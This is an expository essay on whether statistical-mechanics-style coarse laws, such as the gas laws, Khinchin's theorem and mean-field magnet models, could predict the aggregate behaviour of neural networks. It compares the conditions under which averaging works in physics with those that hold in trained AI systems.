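# When coarse predictions of AI behavior hold although the internals are unpredictable

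## Coarse predictions and the conditions they depend on

A litre of air at room temperature contains more than 10²² molecules. Nobody can measure where each one is or compute where it will go next, but we can calculate the pressure without information about any single molecule. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, requires only the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. Some researchers hope to predict the behavior of trained AI systems similarly from a few summary quantities, while most of what happens inside those systems stays unexplained. Whether they can depends on why the gas is predictable and how many of those reasons also apply to AI systems.

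The AI systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or an encoded sentence, into another through many layers of simple operations. The formula's adjustable numbers are its weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. The intermediate results for a given input are the activations. Training starts with random weights. A computer then repeatedly runs the network on examples, calculates the loss, which is the average prediction error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The random choices in training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data, make up the seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text and then usually trained further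 to follow instructions. A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model writes down, such as running code or sending a message, and feeds the results back to it as more text until the task ends.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation and know the exact rule that updates them. But they call theories that would track individual weights in practical systems "all but hopeless" because those systems are too complex. They expect a "mechanics" of learning based on aggregate quantities, such as the loss, to succeed instead.

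People who share this hope often compare machine learning to the early study of steam and gases. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Who Builds Big Pictures From Small Details*, the physicist Lenka Zdeborová recalls that steam engines ran for decades before thermodynamics explained them. She says that somebody now has to find the thermodynamics of machine learning, though she also calls this goal probably unreasonable. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares today's scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and its data, to the empirical gas laws that engineers used before there was a theory of gases. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the limited upside of interpretability*, is more pessimistic but also favors coarse models. It argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent in fine detail may be to run it in its actual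 environment, so coarse models are the realistic source of robust predictions, though these predictions are limited.

A narrower argument appeared on an AI safety forum in 2026, in response to the claim that humans cannot secure a matrix of 175 billion numbers. According to this argument, the same standard would mean that nobody could secure an engine full of gas, and the useful things to study in a network are most likely at a much higher level than single weights, as pressure is at a much higher level than single molecules. Critics questioned whether coarse laws exist for networks, since one weight can matter much more than one molecule. They added that a sound law about bulk behavior may still describe the wrong quantities. For example, it is a firm prediction that no AI will travel faster than light, but that prediction is no help.

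### Describing a system and predicting it

The microstate of a system is its full detailed state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) describes the microstate of a gas of n molecules with 6n numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. The microstate of a neural network is all its weights, plus all its activations when the network is in use. A coarse variable, such as pressure, average loss, or the share of requests on which a system fails, gives each microstate exactly one value, which many microstates can share. For example, swapping two molecules of the same kind changes the microstate but not the pressure. Coarse-graining is the step from the detailed description to the coarse one.

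Anyone can define a coarse description of any system by choosing something to count or average. A closed coarse law, which predicts later values of the coarse variables from their earlier values alone, is much rarer.

An accurate summary of a system's current state may not be enough to predict that summary's next value. Suppose 100 coins, 80 of them showing heads, each turn over with probability 0.1 at every step, independently of the rest. The expected number of heads after one step is 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 74, whichever coins show heads. The expected count follows a closed law, meaning that it depends only on the current count. Now suppose four coins sit in a ring, and at each step every coin whose left-hand neighbor shows heads turns over, all at the same time. If two adjacent coins show heads, the next step again has two heads, but if heads and tails alternate, the next step has four.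 The number of heads describes both systems equally well, but in the ring the next count also depends on the arrangement.

In symbols, let x be the microstate, f the rule that moves it one step forward, and q the coarse-graining. A closed coarse law exists if some rule F satisfies

q(f(x)) = F(q(x))

for every microstate x that can occur. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) gives the condition in words: letting the detailed state evolve and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then applying the coarse law. If that holds for one step, it holds for any finite number of steps.

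For systems that involve chance, *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) uses an information-based definition of closure. A coarse level is closed if knowing the whole detailed past predicts the coarse future no better than knowing only the coarse past. Any improvement in prediction from the detailed past measures how far the level is from being closed, and a small improvement may not matter in practice.

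Rosas tested this on Hopfield networks, simple networks in which every neuron connects to every other and the network settles into one of several stored patterns. Each neuron responds to the others only through a few totals, the overlaps between the network's current state and each stored pattern. These overlaps form a closed level because they fix the odds of retrieving each pattern, and knowing the states of individual neurons does not improve the prediction. In networks of 400 neurons that stored rotated and mirrored versions of the letters G, J and R, Rosas compared coarse variables that respected the patterns' symmetries with randomly chosen ones of the same size. The symmetric variables predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than the random ones did. Random coarse-grainings are typically not closed, so there is little reason to expect a summary of a network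 to be closed just because it is convenient.

Computers have closed levels because engineers build them that way. When a program runs the command c=a+b, the value of c depends on a and b and on nothing else about the transistors. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain what makes something software. Nobody designs such a level into the weights of a trained network. The network may still have one, but the paper cites deep learning as the case where even a complete description of the parts and their interactions may not reveal where that level is.

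Many useful predictions relate a coarse variable to a control parameter, a quantity that someone varies from outside, such as temperature, model size or training time. For example, the ideal gas law gives the pressure of a gas in equilibrium at a given temperature and volume, regardless of how the gas reached equilibrium.

### Where the predictability comes from

A familiar source of coarse predictability is averaging. When a coarse variable adds up small contributions from very many parts, the deviations of the parts largely cancel, and for a gas a theorem about such sums makes this precise. Large-scale behavior can also be predictable because it is insensitive to most details. Water and many oils obey the same equations of flow although their molecules have little in common, and the equations differ only in a few numbers such as viscosity. Simon and colleagues describe how, as physicists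 zoom out, most details "wash out" and a handful of aggregate effects remain. Steering toward a goal makes behavior predictable in a different way, by correcting deviations. A thermostat corrects whatever pushes a room away from its setting, which keeps the room near 20 degrees in most weather, so one can forecast the temperature without knowing when the heater will switch on.

A forecast that rests on steering needs a correct idea of the goal and a system competent enough to reach it. It can do without a large number of parts. For the other two sources, there are five conditions to check in each case:

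1. The system has many parts, and no small group of them dominates.
2. The parts influence one another weakly, or only over short distances.
3. The coarse variable is a suitable one, meaning that it obeys a law of its own at least approximately.
4. The system loses the memory of its start, so that different beginnings lead to the same coarse values.
5. The control parameters lie well away from any threshold at which the behavior changes.

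Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, and it describes real gases, which have finitely many, very well. Simon and colleagues report that many theorists believe something similar about large networks, namely that practical ones are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. No one has proved this or even stated it precisely. Unlike the molecules in a litre of air, a few individual weights can matter enormously to the whole network. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set to zero the few weights that earlier work had identified as critical in five language models. In one of them, with 7 billion weights, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 9.59 to 42,024, and it rose by orders of magnitude in the other four as well. Zeroing the largest weights in five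 further models had no measurable effect, but size alone proved a poor guide to which weights are critical, so those models may have critical weights elsewhere. The experiment also removes weights by hand, which ordinary training and use do not do, so it is stronger evidence against treating weights as interchangeable than against forecasting the loss of an intact network.

The analogy looks weaker on the second condition, which concerns coupling. Boltzmann's derivation of the equilibrium distribution of molecules assumes that they do not interact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result is a good approximation for dilute gases but fails for liquids and solids. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) classes neural networks among strongly coupled systems. But the Hopfield network is a reason not to read the condition too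 strictly. Every neuron in it influences every other, yet a closed law still holds because each connection is weak and the influence passes through a few totals. Similarly, in certain mathematical limits of very wide networks, it is enough to follow the neurons as a population.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple, general law, or at least do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. The choice of variable can matter a great deal. When the model with 7 billion weights was damaged, its perplexity rose more than four-thousandfold, but its score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent.

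The starting state stops mattering in a gas, but only sometimes in AI systems. When the wall confining a gas to the left half of a box is removed, the gas soon fills the whole box, and its pressure is then the same as if it had started on the right. In neural networks, whether the start matters depends on the quantity being predicted. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with quite different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input, but they also cite work in which seemingly small changes to the training setup lead to fundamentally different solutions. Agents depend on their earlier steps more directly, because the text of those steps usually goes back into the model, and an early mistake can affect everything after it.

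*Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) describes how a system behaves near a threshold, where a small change in a control parameter can push it into a different regime. The system recovers from disturbances more slowly, its parts become more correlated, and its fluctuations grow. At critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetization, these changes undermine the averaging itself. They can also warn that a transition is near, though they don't show exactly when it will happen.

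### Average forecasts, single systems and guarantees

"Predictable" can mean at least three things, each harder to establish than the one before. The first is that we can forecast an average over many systems, runs or inputs, such as the average loss of networks of a given size trained on a given amount of data. The second is that we can forecast the behavior of one particular system, which is harder because the average may not describe any actual member of the group. Suppose a thousand networks that differ only in seed fail on 1 percent of requests on average. Each network might fail on 1 percent, or ten might fail on every request and the other 990 on none, so a company deploying one of them needs to know more than the average. Physicists call a quantity self-averaging when its variation between comparable systems vanishes as the systems grow. For such a quantity, a forecast of the average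 also works for an individual system if the system is large.

A behavioral guarantee is a claim that a system's behavior stays within stated limits over a stated range of conditions. It has to hold in the worst case in that range, including on inputs nobody has tried.

For the pressure of a litre of air, these claims are nearly equivalent because departures from the average are too small to notice. Even so, the pressure is not guaranteed to stay near its average forever. A theorem of Henri Poincaré implies that a gas in a sealed box must eventually return arbitrarily close to its initial state. A gas that began in the left half will therefore gather there again, but only after a wait too long to matter in engineering.

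Simon and colleagues want their theory to support safety work, but the research they build on favors accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Their program could succeed at making such predictions without proving any guarantees, much as a builder could know how pressure relates to efficiency without knowing which boiler would burst. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain in *You Are What You Eat* that good averages can mislead because two networks can perform equally well on the training data, yet compute their answers in essentially different ways and so behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing alone cannot assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. A measured failure rate is an average over the test inputs, and applying it to other inputs requires some further reason to think the system handles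 them in the same way.

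## A gas and a chain of springs: averaging over many parts

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained the pressure of a gas as the average effect of many molecules hitting the walls of its container. In *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024) call this the first primitive form of statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behavior of large bodies from the motion of their molecules. The average over a huge number of impacts hardly varies.

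Suppose a system has N parts and each contributes some amount to a total, as each molecule contributes its kinetic energy to the energy of a gas. Let every contribution have the same mean μ and the same variance σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose also that the contributions are independent, so that knowing some of them does not help to predict the rest. Means add up, so the total has mean Nμ. Variances of independent quantities add up too, so the total has variance Nσ² and standard deviation σ√N, which is the typical size of its fluctuations. Relative to the mean, the fluctuations are

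σ√N / (Nμ) = (σ/μ) / √N.

If σ equals μ, a single part typically differs from its mean by as much as the mean itself. A total over 100 such parts fluctuates by about 10 percent of its mean, and a total over 10²² parts by about one hundred-billionth. By the law of large numbers, as N grows, the average of N independent contributions with the same distribution comes arbitrarily close to μ with a probability that approaches 1, although each contribution remains as unpredictable as before.

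Chibbaro, Rondoni and Vulpiani (2014), in a paper also called *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, show that the energy of a body at a fixed temperature follows the same 1/√N rule. The fluctuations are negligible for most purposes, but Einstein realized that physicists could use the size of these fluctuations to work out the number of atoms.

Real parts usually influence one another or respond to a common cause, so their deviations partly go together. The correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 for independent contributions and 1 for contributions that always rise and fall in step. If every pair of parts has the same correlation, the variance of the total contains N terms of size σ² and N(N−1) terms of size ρσ². Dividing their sum by N² gives the variance of the average:

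[Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N].

As N grows, (1−ρ)/N shrinks toward zero but ρ stays fixed. With ρ = 0.01 and N = 1,000,000, the variance is 0.010001σ², so the average of a million parts fluctuates about as much as the average of 100 independent ones, and adding another billion parts would change almost nothing. A correlation of 0.01 is also easy to overlook, because knowing one part's value reduces the variance of another by only 0.01 percent.

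The range of correlations can matter more than their strength. Suppose the million parts form separate groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups. The variance of the average is then 5.5σ²/N, the same as for about 182,000 independent parts. A strong correlation among a few neighbors therefore raises the variance far less here than a very weak one shared by all the parts. This is why a magnet near its critical temperature, where correlations extend across the whole material, differs so much from a gas.

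### Ergodicity and the experiment of 1955

The calculation above averages over the possible states of a system, but a gas is in only one state at a time. A pressure gauge instead averages over time, across the impacts that happen while it responds. Ludwig Boltzmann's ergodic hypothesis connects the two kinds of average. *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics* (Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as ergodic if its long-run time averages equal its averages over all accessible states, for every quantity that depends on the state and for almost every starting state. For an isolated gas, the accessible states are all those with the same total energy, and the average weights them equally. We can also ask whether one long run of a language-model agent is representative of all its possible runs.

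Ergodicity is a strong condition. If any quantity other than the energy stays constant, its time average equals its starting value, so the system is not ergodic. In 1923 Enrico Fermi extended a result of Poincaré's and concluded that such systems are exceptions, and most physicists considered the problem solved.

Three decades later Fermi returned to it with John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou, using one of the first electronic computers, the MANIAC I at Los Alamos. *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I* (Fermi, Pasta and Ulam, 1955) describes a simulated chain of up to 64 points with fixed ends, in which each point pulls on its neighbors as if through springs. In an ordinary spring the force is proportional to the stretch. The team added a small nonlinear term, such as one proportional to the square or the cube of the stretch. At the largest displacement, this term was about a tenth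 of the ordinary force.

Without that term, the chain has as many independent patterns of vibration, called modes, as it has moving points, and each mode keeps its energy forever. Mode 1 is a single arch, mode 2 has two arches that swing in opposite directions, and higher modes have more, shorter arches. With the extra term, the modes exchange energy. The team expected energy that started in mode 1 to spread gradually until all the modes had equal shares, a state called equipartition, and mainly wanted to measure how long this would take.

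At first the energy spread to mode 2 and then to mode 3, but the spreading stopped. Mode 2 grew until it had more energy than all the others together, then mode 3 took over, and only the first few modes exchanged energy. Eventually the energy of mode 1 came back to within one percent of its initial value. Other spring forces and starting shapes gave similar results. *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam, and a mysterious lady* (Dauxois, 2008) reports that the team nearly missed the energy's return. The computer was so slow that their early runs ended while the energy was still spreading, and they saw it return only because one day nobody stopped the machine when planned. Tsingou had programmed the calculation, but for decades most physicists left her name out when referring to the problem.

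The KAM theorem, which Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1954 and Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser later completed, explains how a chain can fail to mix. It concerns integrable systems, which have as many conserved quantities as independent ways of moving. The chain without the nonlinear term is integrable because the energy of every mode stays constant. The conserved quantities confine each motion to a surface shaped like a many-dimensional doughnut, which is a tiny part of the states with the same energy. Most of these surfaces survive a small disturbance with a slight deformation, and the share that survives approaches 1 as the disturbance approaches zero. A motion that starts on a surviving surface never leaves it.

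The linear chain does not meet one of the theorem's technical conditions, so applying the theorem to the 1955 experiment took further work. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou problem after 70 years* that the mathematician Bob Rink proved that almost all motions of such chains at sufficiently low energy are quasiperiodic, meaning that they combine a fixed set of frequencies and never settle down. Strong disturbances have a different effect. In simulations of a 32-particle chain by Baldovin and colleagues, the energy keeps returning to mode 1 at 0.07 per particle (in the simulation's units) but spreads over all the modes at 1.2.

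In very large chains, the sharp division between mixing and not mixing seems to disappear, and the chains differ only in how fast they mix. Fu and colleagues argue that the time to equipartition is then proportional to 1/g², where g measures how far the chain departs from the most suitable integrable system. Reducing g to a tenth makes equipartition take a hundred times as long. For some of these chains, the most suitable integrable system is the Toda chain, which is nonlinear. Measuring the departure from the linear chain instead can give a different law for each model.

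The KAM theorem and the 1/g² law are compatible because the order of the limits matters. If the number of particles stays fixed while g shrinks, the surviving surfaces dominate. If the number of particles grows first, the modes' frequencies lie so close together that energy can pass between modes along many routes. In chains where every vibration stays in one place, the wait grows faster as g shrinks (1/g⁴ or 1/g⁶ in some ranges), and nobody knows whether mixing stops altogether below some value of g. *Random initial data and average shock time in the Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou chain* (2025) points to special starting states that lead to periodic motions and never reach equilibrium.

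### Khinchin's theorem

Statistical mechanics works well even though a simple chain of springs can fail to be ergodic. Ergodicity would not explain its success anyway, because a system takes far longer to visit all its accessible states than a pressure gauge takes to settle. Baldovin and colleagues cite Boltzmann's estimate that a ball of air with a radius of 1 centimeter would take about 10 to the power 10¹⁴ seconds to reach a state in which the concentration of molecules is 1 percent off its average, which is vastly longer than the age of the universe.

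The Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin therefore asked for less. He considered only systems with very many parts, allowed exceptions for a small share of starting states, and restricted himself to sum functions, which have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_N(x_N),

where xᵢ is the position and momentum of particle i alone. The total kinetic energy is an example. Write f̄ for the time average of such a function and ⟨f⟩ for its average over all states of the same energy. Khinchin proved that

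Prob( |f̄ − ⟨f⟩| / |⟨f⟩| ≥ K₁N^(−1/4) ) ≤ K₂N^(−1/4),

where K₁ and K₂ are constants that do not depend on N, and the probability is the share of starting states for which the inequality in brackets holds.

If both constants are 1, then for 10²² particles N^(−1/4) is about 0.000003, so all but about three in a million starting states give a time average within three millionths of the predicted value. For 100 particles, N^(−1/4) is about 0.3. The theorem is then too weak to give a useful prediction, because it allows the time average to be off by 30 percent or more for almost a third of the starting states.

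The proof is short. For particles that do not interact, the mean and variance of f both grow in proportion to N, so its relative fluctuations shrink as 1/√N, as in the calculation for independent parts. Averaging f over time cannot increase its spread across starting states. An elementary inequality then limits how many starting states can have a time average far from the mean, and choosing N^(−1/4) as the tolerance gives the theorem. The proof uses only one fact about the motion, that it leaves the average over states unchanged. Almost every state already has a value of f close to the mean, so the time average depends little on which states the system visits.

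Khinchin's theorem does not apply to the energy of mode 1 in the 1955 experiment, because that energy is not a sum function of the particles. It depends on the square of a weighted sum of all their velocities, so it contains products of different particles' velocities. The starting state, with all the energy in one mode, was also very unusual.

The theorem requires the total energy to be a sum function too, which means that the particles do not interact. Yet a gas reaches equilibrium through collisions, and Khinchin himself called this restriction a methodological paradox. Peter Mazur and Jan van der Linden largely removed it in 1963 by extending the result to particles with short-range forces. They divided the system into large blocks, which affect each other only through their surfaces. In a cube of 1,000 by 1,000 by 1,000 molecules, for instance, only about 0.6 percent lie on the surface.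 The energies of the blocks are therefore almost independent, even though the molecules inside each block are not. Their result holds except at a finite number of temperatures, where the material may undergo a phase transition.

### Equilibrium without chaos

Statistical mechanics can make correct predictions about a system without chaos, although many physicists expected it to depend on chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. Lucente and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on chains without chaos, including the linear chain, in which modes never exchange energy. They started a chain of 1,000 particles with only some of its modes in motion and recorded the velocity of one particle. Over a long enough time, the velocities followed the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the bell curve that statistical mechanics predicts for a particle in equilibrium.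 This requires many moving modes, and the waiting time grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

They also simulated chains with springs of random stiffness, using unusual starting states in which only a quarter of the particles were moving. Across 100,000 starts, the long-run energy of a quarter of the chain stayed close to the predicted value, with relative fluctuations that shrank as the chain grew. The prediction held even though many of the vibrations in these chains stay confined to a short stretch and cannot carry energy far.

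The results for the Toda chain were more mixed. In a chain of 256 particles, the average kinetic and potential energy of a stretch of 16 particles agreed with the theory, although each value came from a single long run. But the specific heat, the energy needed to raise the temperature by one degree, depended strongly on the starting state. Baldovin and colleagues had earlier reported that the specific heat agreed well with the theory, so the prediction may hold for some kinds of starting state and fail for others. Equipartition among the ordinary modes also fails at very low energy.

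Lucente and colleagues conclude that reaching equilibrium is a property of a quantity, not of a system. In the linear chain, the energies of the modes never even out. But if one describes the same motion using randomly chosen mixtures of the modes, the energy almost always spreads evenly over the mixtures.

Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, lists several gaps in Khinchin's approach. The theorem concerns averages over infinite time, while real measurements are brief. This objection seems the least serious, because a sum function is close to its average in almost every state, so a short average is usually accurate too. The starting states that the theorem neglects are a bigger problem. They are a small share of the total, but some are easy to produce. Only a fraction 1/2^N of the states of a gas have all N molecules in the left half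 of the box, but pulling out a partition that confined the gas there produces one. The theorem does not explain why that gas then expands.

It also doesn't explain why all states of the same energy should count equally. If another conserved quantity keeps the system within part of these states, an average over all of them may be the wrong one. Frigg points out that other ways of weighting the states can give quite different predictions. Khinchin's class of quantities, sum functions, is also narrow, and Chibbaro and colleagues agree that it is too limited for dense systems.

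Peter Vranas proposed weakening ergodicity instead of restricting the quantities, a repair Frigg also discusses. The weaker condition requires ergodicity only on all but a small share ε of the states. Simulations suggest that large chains of the 1955 type and some model gases satisfy it, though Vranas regards the general conclusion as tentative.

### Parts that interact strongly

Molecules in a gas barely affect each other most of the time, but a collision can completely change a molecule's direction and speed. Animals in an ecosystem are similar, since a rabbit that meets a fox may die. In *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?*, Strevens asks how such systems can have simple laws for their totals when what happens to each part depends so heavily on the others.

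Strevens's answer starts from a method that physicists and biologists already use. They give each part a probability of behaving in a certain way, and make two assumptions:

1. The probability depends only on coarse variables, such as the number of foxes, and not on details such as where each fox is.
2. The outcomes for different parts are independent, given those coarse variables.

In Strevens's example, each rabbit has a 25 percent chance of being eaten within a month, half of the survivors are female, and each surviving female has two offspring on average. Of 1,000 rabbits, about 750 survive, and the 375 females among them produce 750 young, which makes 1,500 rabbits. The population grows by 50 percent a month, whatever happens to any particular rabbit. This is a closed coarse law, but an approximate one that becomes more accurate as the population grows. By the 1/√N rule, the number of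 deaths typically varies by about 14 among 1,000 rabbits and by about 430 among a million, which is a much smaller share of the population.

Both assumptions look false. A rabbit that starts the month beside a fox's den is in more danger than other rabbits, and a fox that has just eaten one rabbit may leave the next alone. Strevens defends the assumptions with the example of a tossed coin. Whether it lands heads depends on how fast it spins, but the speeds that give heads and tails alternate in narrow bands of about equal width. Strevens calls this property microconstancy. Because of it, nearly any smooth spread of speeds gives heads about half the time. This result fails if the speeds cluster so tightly that most fall into the bands for heads.

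It can also preserve independence when the parts interact. If two coins collide in mid-air, the collision changes how each one lands. But as long as its effect on the spin speeds is roughly linear over small ranges, it only stretches and tilts the bands. The coins still show the same face about half the time, so seeing how one landed doesn't help you guess the other. Sensitivity to small details helps here, because when a tiny change in speed turns heads into tails, you can infer almost nothing from the outcome about the circumstances that produced it.

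Strevens argues in his book *Bigger than Chaos* that molecules and animals have this property, but admits in the paper that applying the condition on interactions to predators and prey is largely a matter of faith. Schwarz, in *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos*, finds the book's derivations sketchy, especially for the rabbits. He doubts that one could derive a population law from laws about individual animals even in principle, because there are no exact laws for how a rabbit behaves and no ecosystem is isolated from its surroundings. Schwarz also objects that Strevens never explains what the probabilities are. But he thinks the mathematics still works if one treats them as summaries of patterns, since any sufficiently irregular set of starting speeds will produce about the same proportion of heads. That reading seems safer, though it requires someone to check the irregularity in each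 case.

The second assumption is more likely to fail in practice. Suppose a hard winter or a disease affects all the rabbits at once and gives their deaths a correlation of 0.01. In a population of a million, the share that dies in a month would then typically vary by about 4.3 percentage points around 25 percent, instead of by 0.04 points. The number of rabbits is then not enough for a good forecast. If the forecaster also knows how hard the winter is and includes it among the coarse variables, the deaths may be independent again and the forecast might be good.

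### Which conditions are needed

Strict ergodicity is not necessary, since many of the linear chain's averages come out right even though it is as far from ergodic as a system can be. Chaos is neither necessary nor sufficient. Baldovin and colleagues describe a chain of coupled rotors, small spinning bodies that each act on their neighbors. At high temperature its motion is chaotic and its average energy agrees with the theory, but its specific heat does not, so checking only the average energy would miss the failure. The specific heat is wrong because each rotor passes on little of its energy, so the energy of a stretch of the chain fluctuates much less than the theory predicts.

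Mixing and sensitivity to small details do help. They can move a system away from an unusual starting state, as when a gas expands into the empty half of a box, and in Strevens's account they keep the outcomes of interacting parts independent. How much they help depends on the time available. Glasses, for example, don't reach equilibrium in any time an experimenter can wait, and their measurable properties still depend on how long ago they formed.

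Averaging depends on the number of effectively independent parts, which can be only 100 in a system of a million. The parts can interact strongly, as colliding gas molecules do, as long as the resulting correlations are small or short-ranged enough for deviations to cancel.

Whether the statistical prediction holds therefore depends on the coarse variable. When a long linear chain starts with many of its modes in motion, the energy of a quarter of the chain settles near the value that statistical mechanics predicts, but during the same motion the energy of each mode stays at its initial value.

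## A magnet near its critical temperature: when averaging fails

Averaging can work well in a material at one temperature and badly at another. An iron magnet loses its magnetization at about 770 °C. Its total magnetization hardly fluctuates far from that temperature, but the fluctuations become much larger close to it, because atoms that act only on their near neighbors become correlated over long distances.

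Physicists study this with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets called spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighboring spins have less energy when they point the same way. States with less energy are more probable, especially at low temperature, so the spins mostly line up at low temperature and stay disordered at high temperature. The microstate is the full list of ups and downs. The coarse variable is the magnetization m, the average of all the spins, which is 1 if they all point up and 0 if half of them do.

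A simpler version is the Curie-Weiss model, in which every spin acts equally weakly on every other. *A surrogate by exchangeability approach to the Curie-Weiss model* (2023) traces it to Pierre Curie in 1895 and Pierre Weiss in 1907. Physicists now treat it as the mean-field approximation of the Ising model, meaning it replaces a spin's few neighbors with the average of all the spins. Kirsch (2019), in *The Curie-Weiss model*, mentions that the model also describes voters who tend to vote like the rest of their constituency. Researchers have since applied it to groups of language-model agents.

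In this model the other spins affect any one spin only through m. Let t be the temperature divided by the critical temperature. The odds that a spin points up rather than down are then e^(2m/t) to 1, which makes its average value tanh(m/t). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. Since all the spins are in the same position, their average must equal the m that produced it:

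m = tanh(m/t).

Suppose that by chance m is 0.01. At t = 1.1 the average spin in response is tanh(0.01/1.1), or about 0.009. This is smaller than the original imbalance, so the imbalance dies out, and m = 0 is the only solution. At t = 0.9 the response is about 0.011, so the imbalance grows until m reaches about 0.53, or −0.53 if it began downward. At t = 0.99 m settles at about ±0.17. The magnetization is an order parameter, a coarse variable whose value identifies the phase the system is in. It is zero above the critical temperature and grows from zero without a jump as the temperature falls below it, which makes the transition continuous.

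### Why the fluctuations grow

A weak external field h, which favors the up direction, changes the equation to m = tanh((m + h)/t). The susceptibility is the change in m per unit of field when the field is very weak. Above the critical temperature, it equals 1/(t − 1), so it grows without limit as t approaches 1.

The random fluctuations of m grow too. Kirsch proves that above the critical temperature the variance of m approaches t/(t − 1) divided by N, where N is the number of spins. At t = 1 this formula breaks down, and the typical fluctuation shrinks only as 1/N^(1/4) instead of 1/√N. To halve it one then needs sixteen times as many spins instead of four times as many. For a million spins these results give the following values:

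| t | Typical fluctuation of m | Independent spins that would fluctuate as much | m in a field of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0014 | 500,000 | 0.001 |
| 1.1 | 0.0033 | 91,000 | 0.01 |
| 1.01 | 0.010 | 9,900 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 850 | 0.14 |

At the critical point, the correlation between any two of the million spins is still only about 0.001, but every pair is correlated, so the effect is the same as that of any weak correlation across a whole population.

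Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, explain the growth with an approximate free energy, a quantity that is lowest in equilibrium. Near the critical point it has the form

F = N(−hm + aτm² + bm⁴),

where τ is the distance from the critical temperature and a and b are positive constants. One can picture F as a valley and m as the position of a ball in it. Without a field, the term in m² forms the sides of the valley near m = 0 and drives m back after a disturbance. At the critical temperature this term vanishes and only the term in m⁴ remains. For m = 0.01, m⁴ is ten thousand times smaller than m², so almost nothing holds m at zero.

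In the Ising model, where spins act only on their neighbors, the correlation length is the distance over which their fluctuations stay noticeably related. Suppose a cube has 1,000 spins along each edge. If the correlation length is 10 spins, the cube contains about a million nearly independent regions. At 100 spins it contains about a thousand, and at 1,000 spins just one. At the critical point, the correlation length of an infinite grid is infinite. Enlarging a finite cube there also enlarges its correlated regions, so the extra spins do little to average out the fluctuations.

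Below the critical temperature, the size of m is predictable but its sign is not. At t = 0.9 and without a field, half of all magnets end with m near +0.53 and half near −0.53, so their average of zero describes none of them. A very weak field can determine the sign. With h = 0.00001, the odds that a single isolated spin points up rise by only about 0.002 percent. But the field acts on all million spins together, and in equilibrium the odds that the whole magnet points up are more than 100,000 to 1. In practice, the field has to act while the magnet cools through the critical temperature, when m is still small and easily changes sign. Once the spins have lined up, the same field would take far too long to reverse them. To predict the sign, a forecaster therefore needs to know about influences that would be negligible at any other temperature.

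### Universality and renormalization

Some properties become more predictable near a critical point. In the Curie-Weiss model, m just below the critical temperature is proportional to the square root of the distance from that temperature, so reducing the distance a hundredfold reduces m tenfold. The power, here 1/2, is called a critical exponent. In the Ising model the exponent is 1/8 in two dimensions and about 0.33 in three, so the same hundredfold reduction leaves m at 56 percent of its value in two dimensions and about 22 percent in three.

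These exponents depend on the number of dimensions, the range of the forces and how many independent directions a spin can point in, but not on most other details of a material. Physicists call this universality. Even carbon dioxide, at the temperature and pressure where its liquid and gas become indistinguishable, has the same exponents as the three-dimensional Ising model, with density in place of magnetization.

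Renormalization explains it. Leo Kadanoff proposed the basic idea in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson turned it into a method of calculation a few years later. For a two-dimensional Ising model, one version goes like this:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of three by three spins.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the nine do.
3. Shrink the picture until the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.

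The result is another grid of spins that behaves approximately like an Ising model at a different temperature, perhaps with some additional weak forces. When the procedure is repeated, a grid that started above its critical temperature looks hotter after every round and ends as random noise, while one that started below it ends with all the spins aligned. A grid exactly at the critical temperature has aligned patches of every size and soon looks statistically the same from one round to the next.

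Most differences between materials, such as a weak force between spins two steps apart, shrink with each round, so materials that began with different forces end with the same large-scale pattern. Only a few quantities grow, mainly the distance from the critical temperature and the external field, and how fast they grow determines the exponents. In the two-dimensional Ising model, each round roughly triples a small distance from the critical temperature. It also cuts the correlation length, measured in spins, to a third, because each new spin replaces a three-by-three block of old ones. The correlation length is therefore inversely proportional to this distance.

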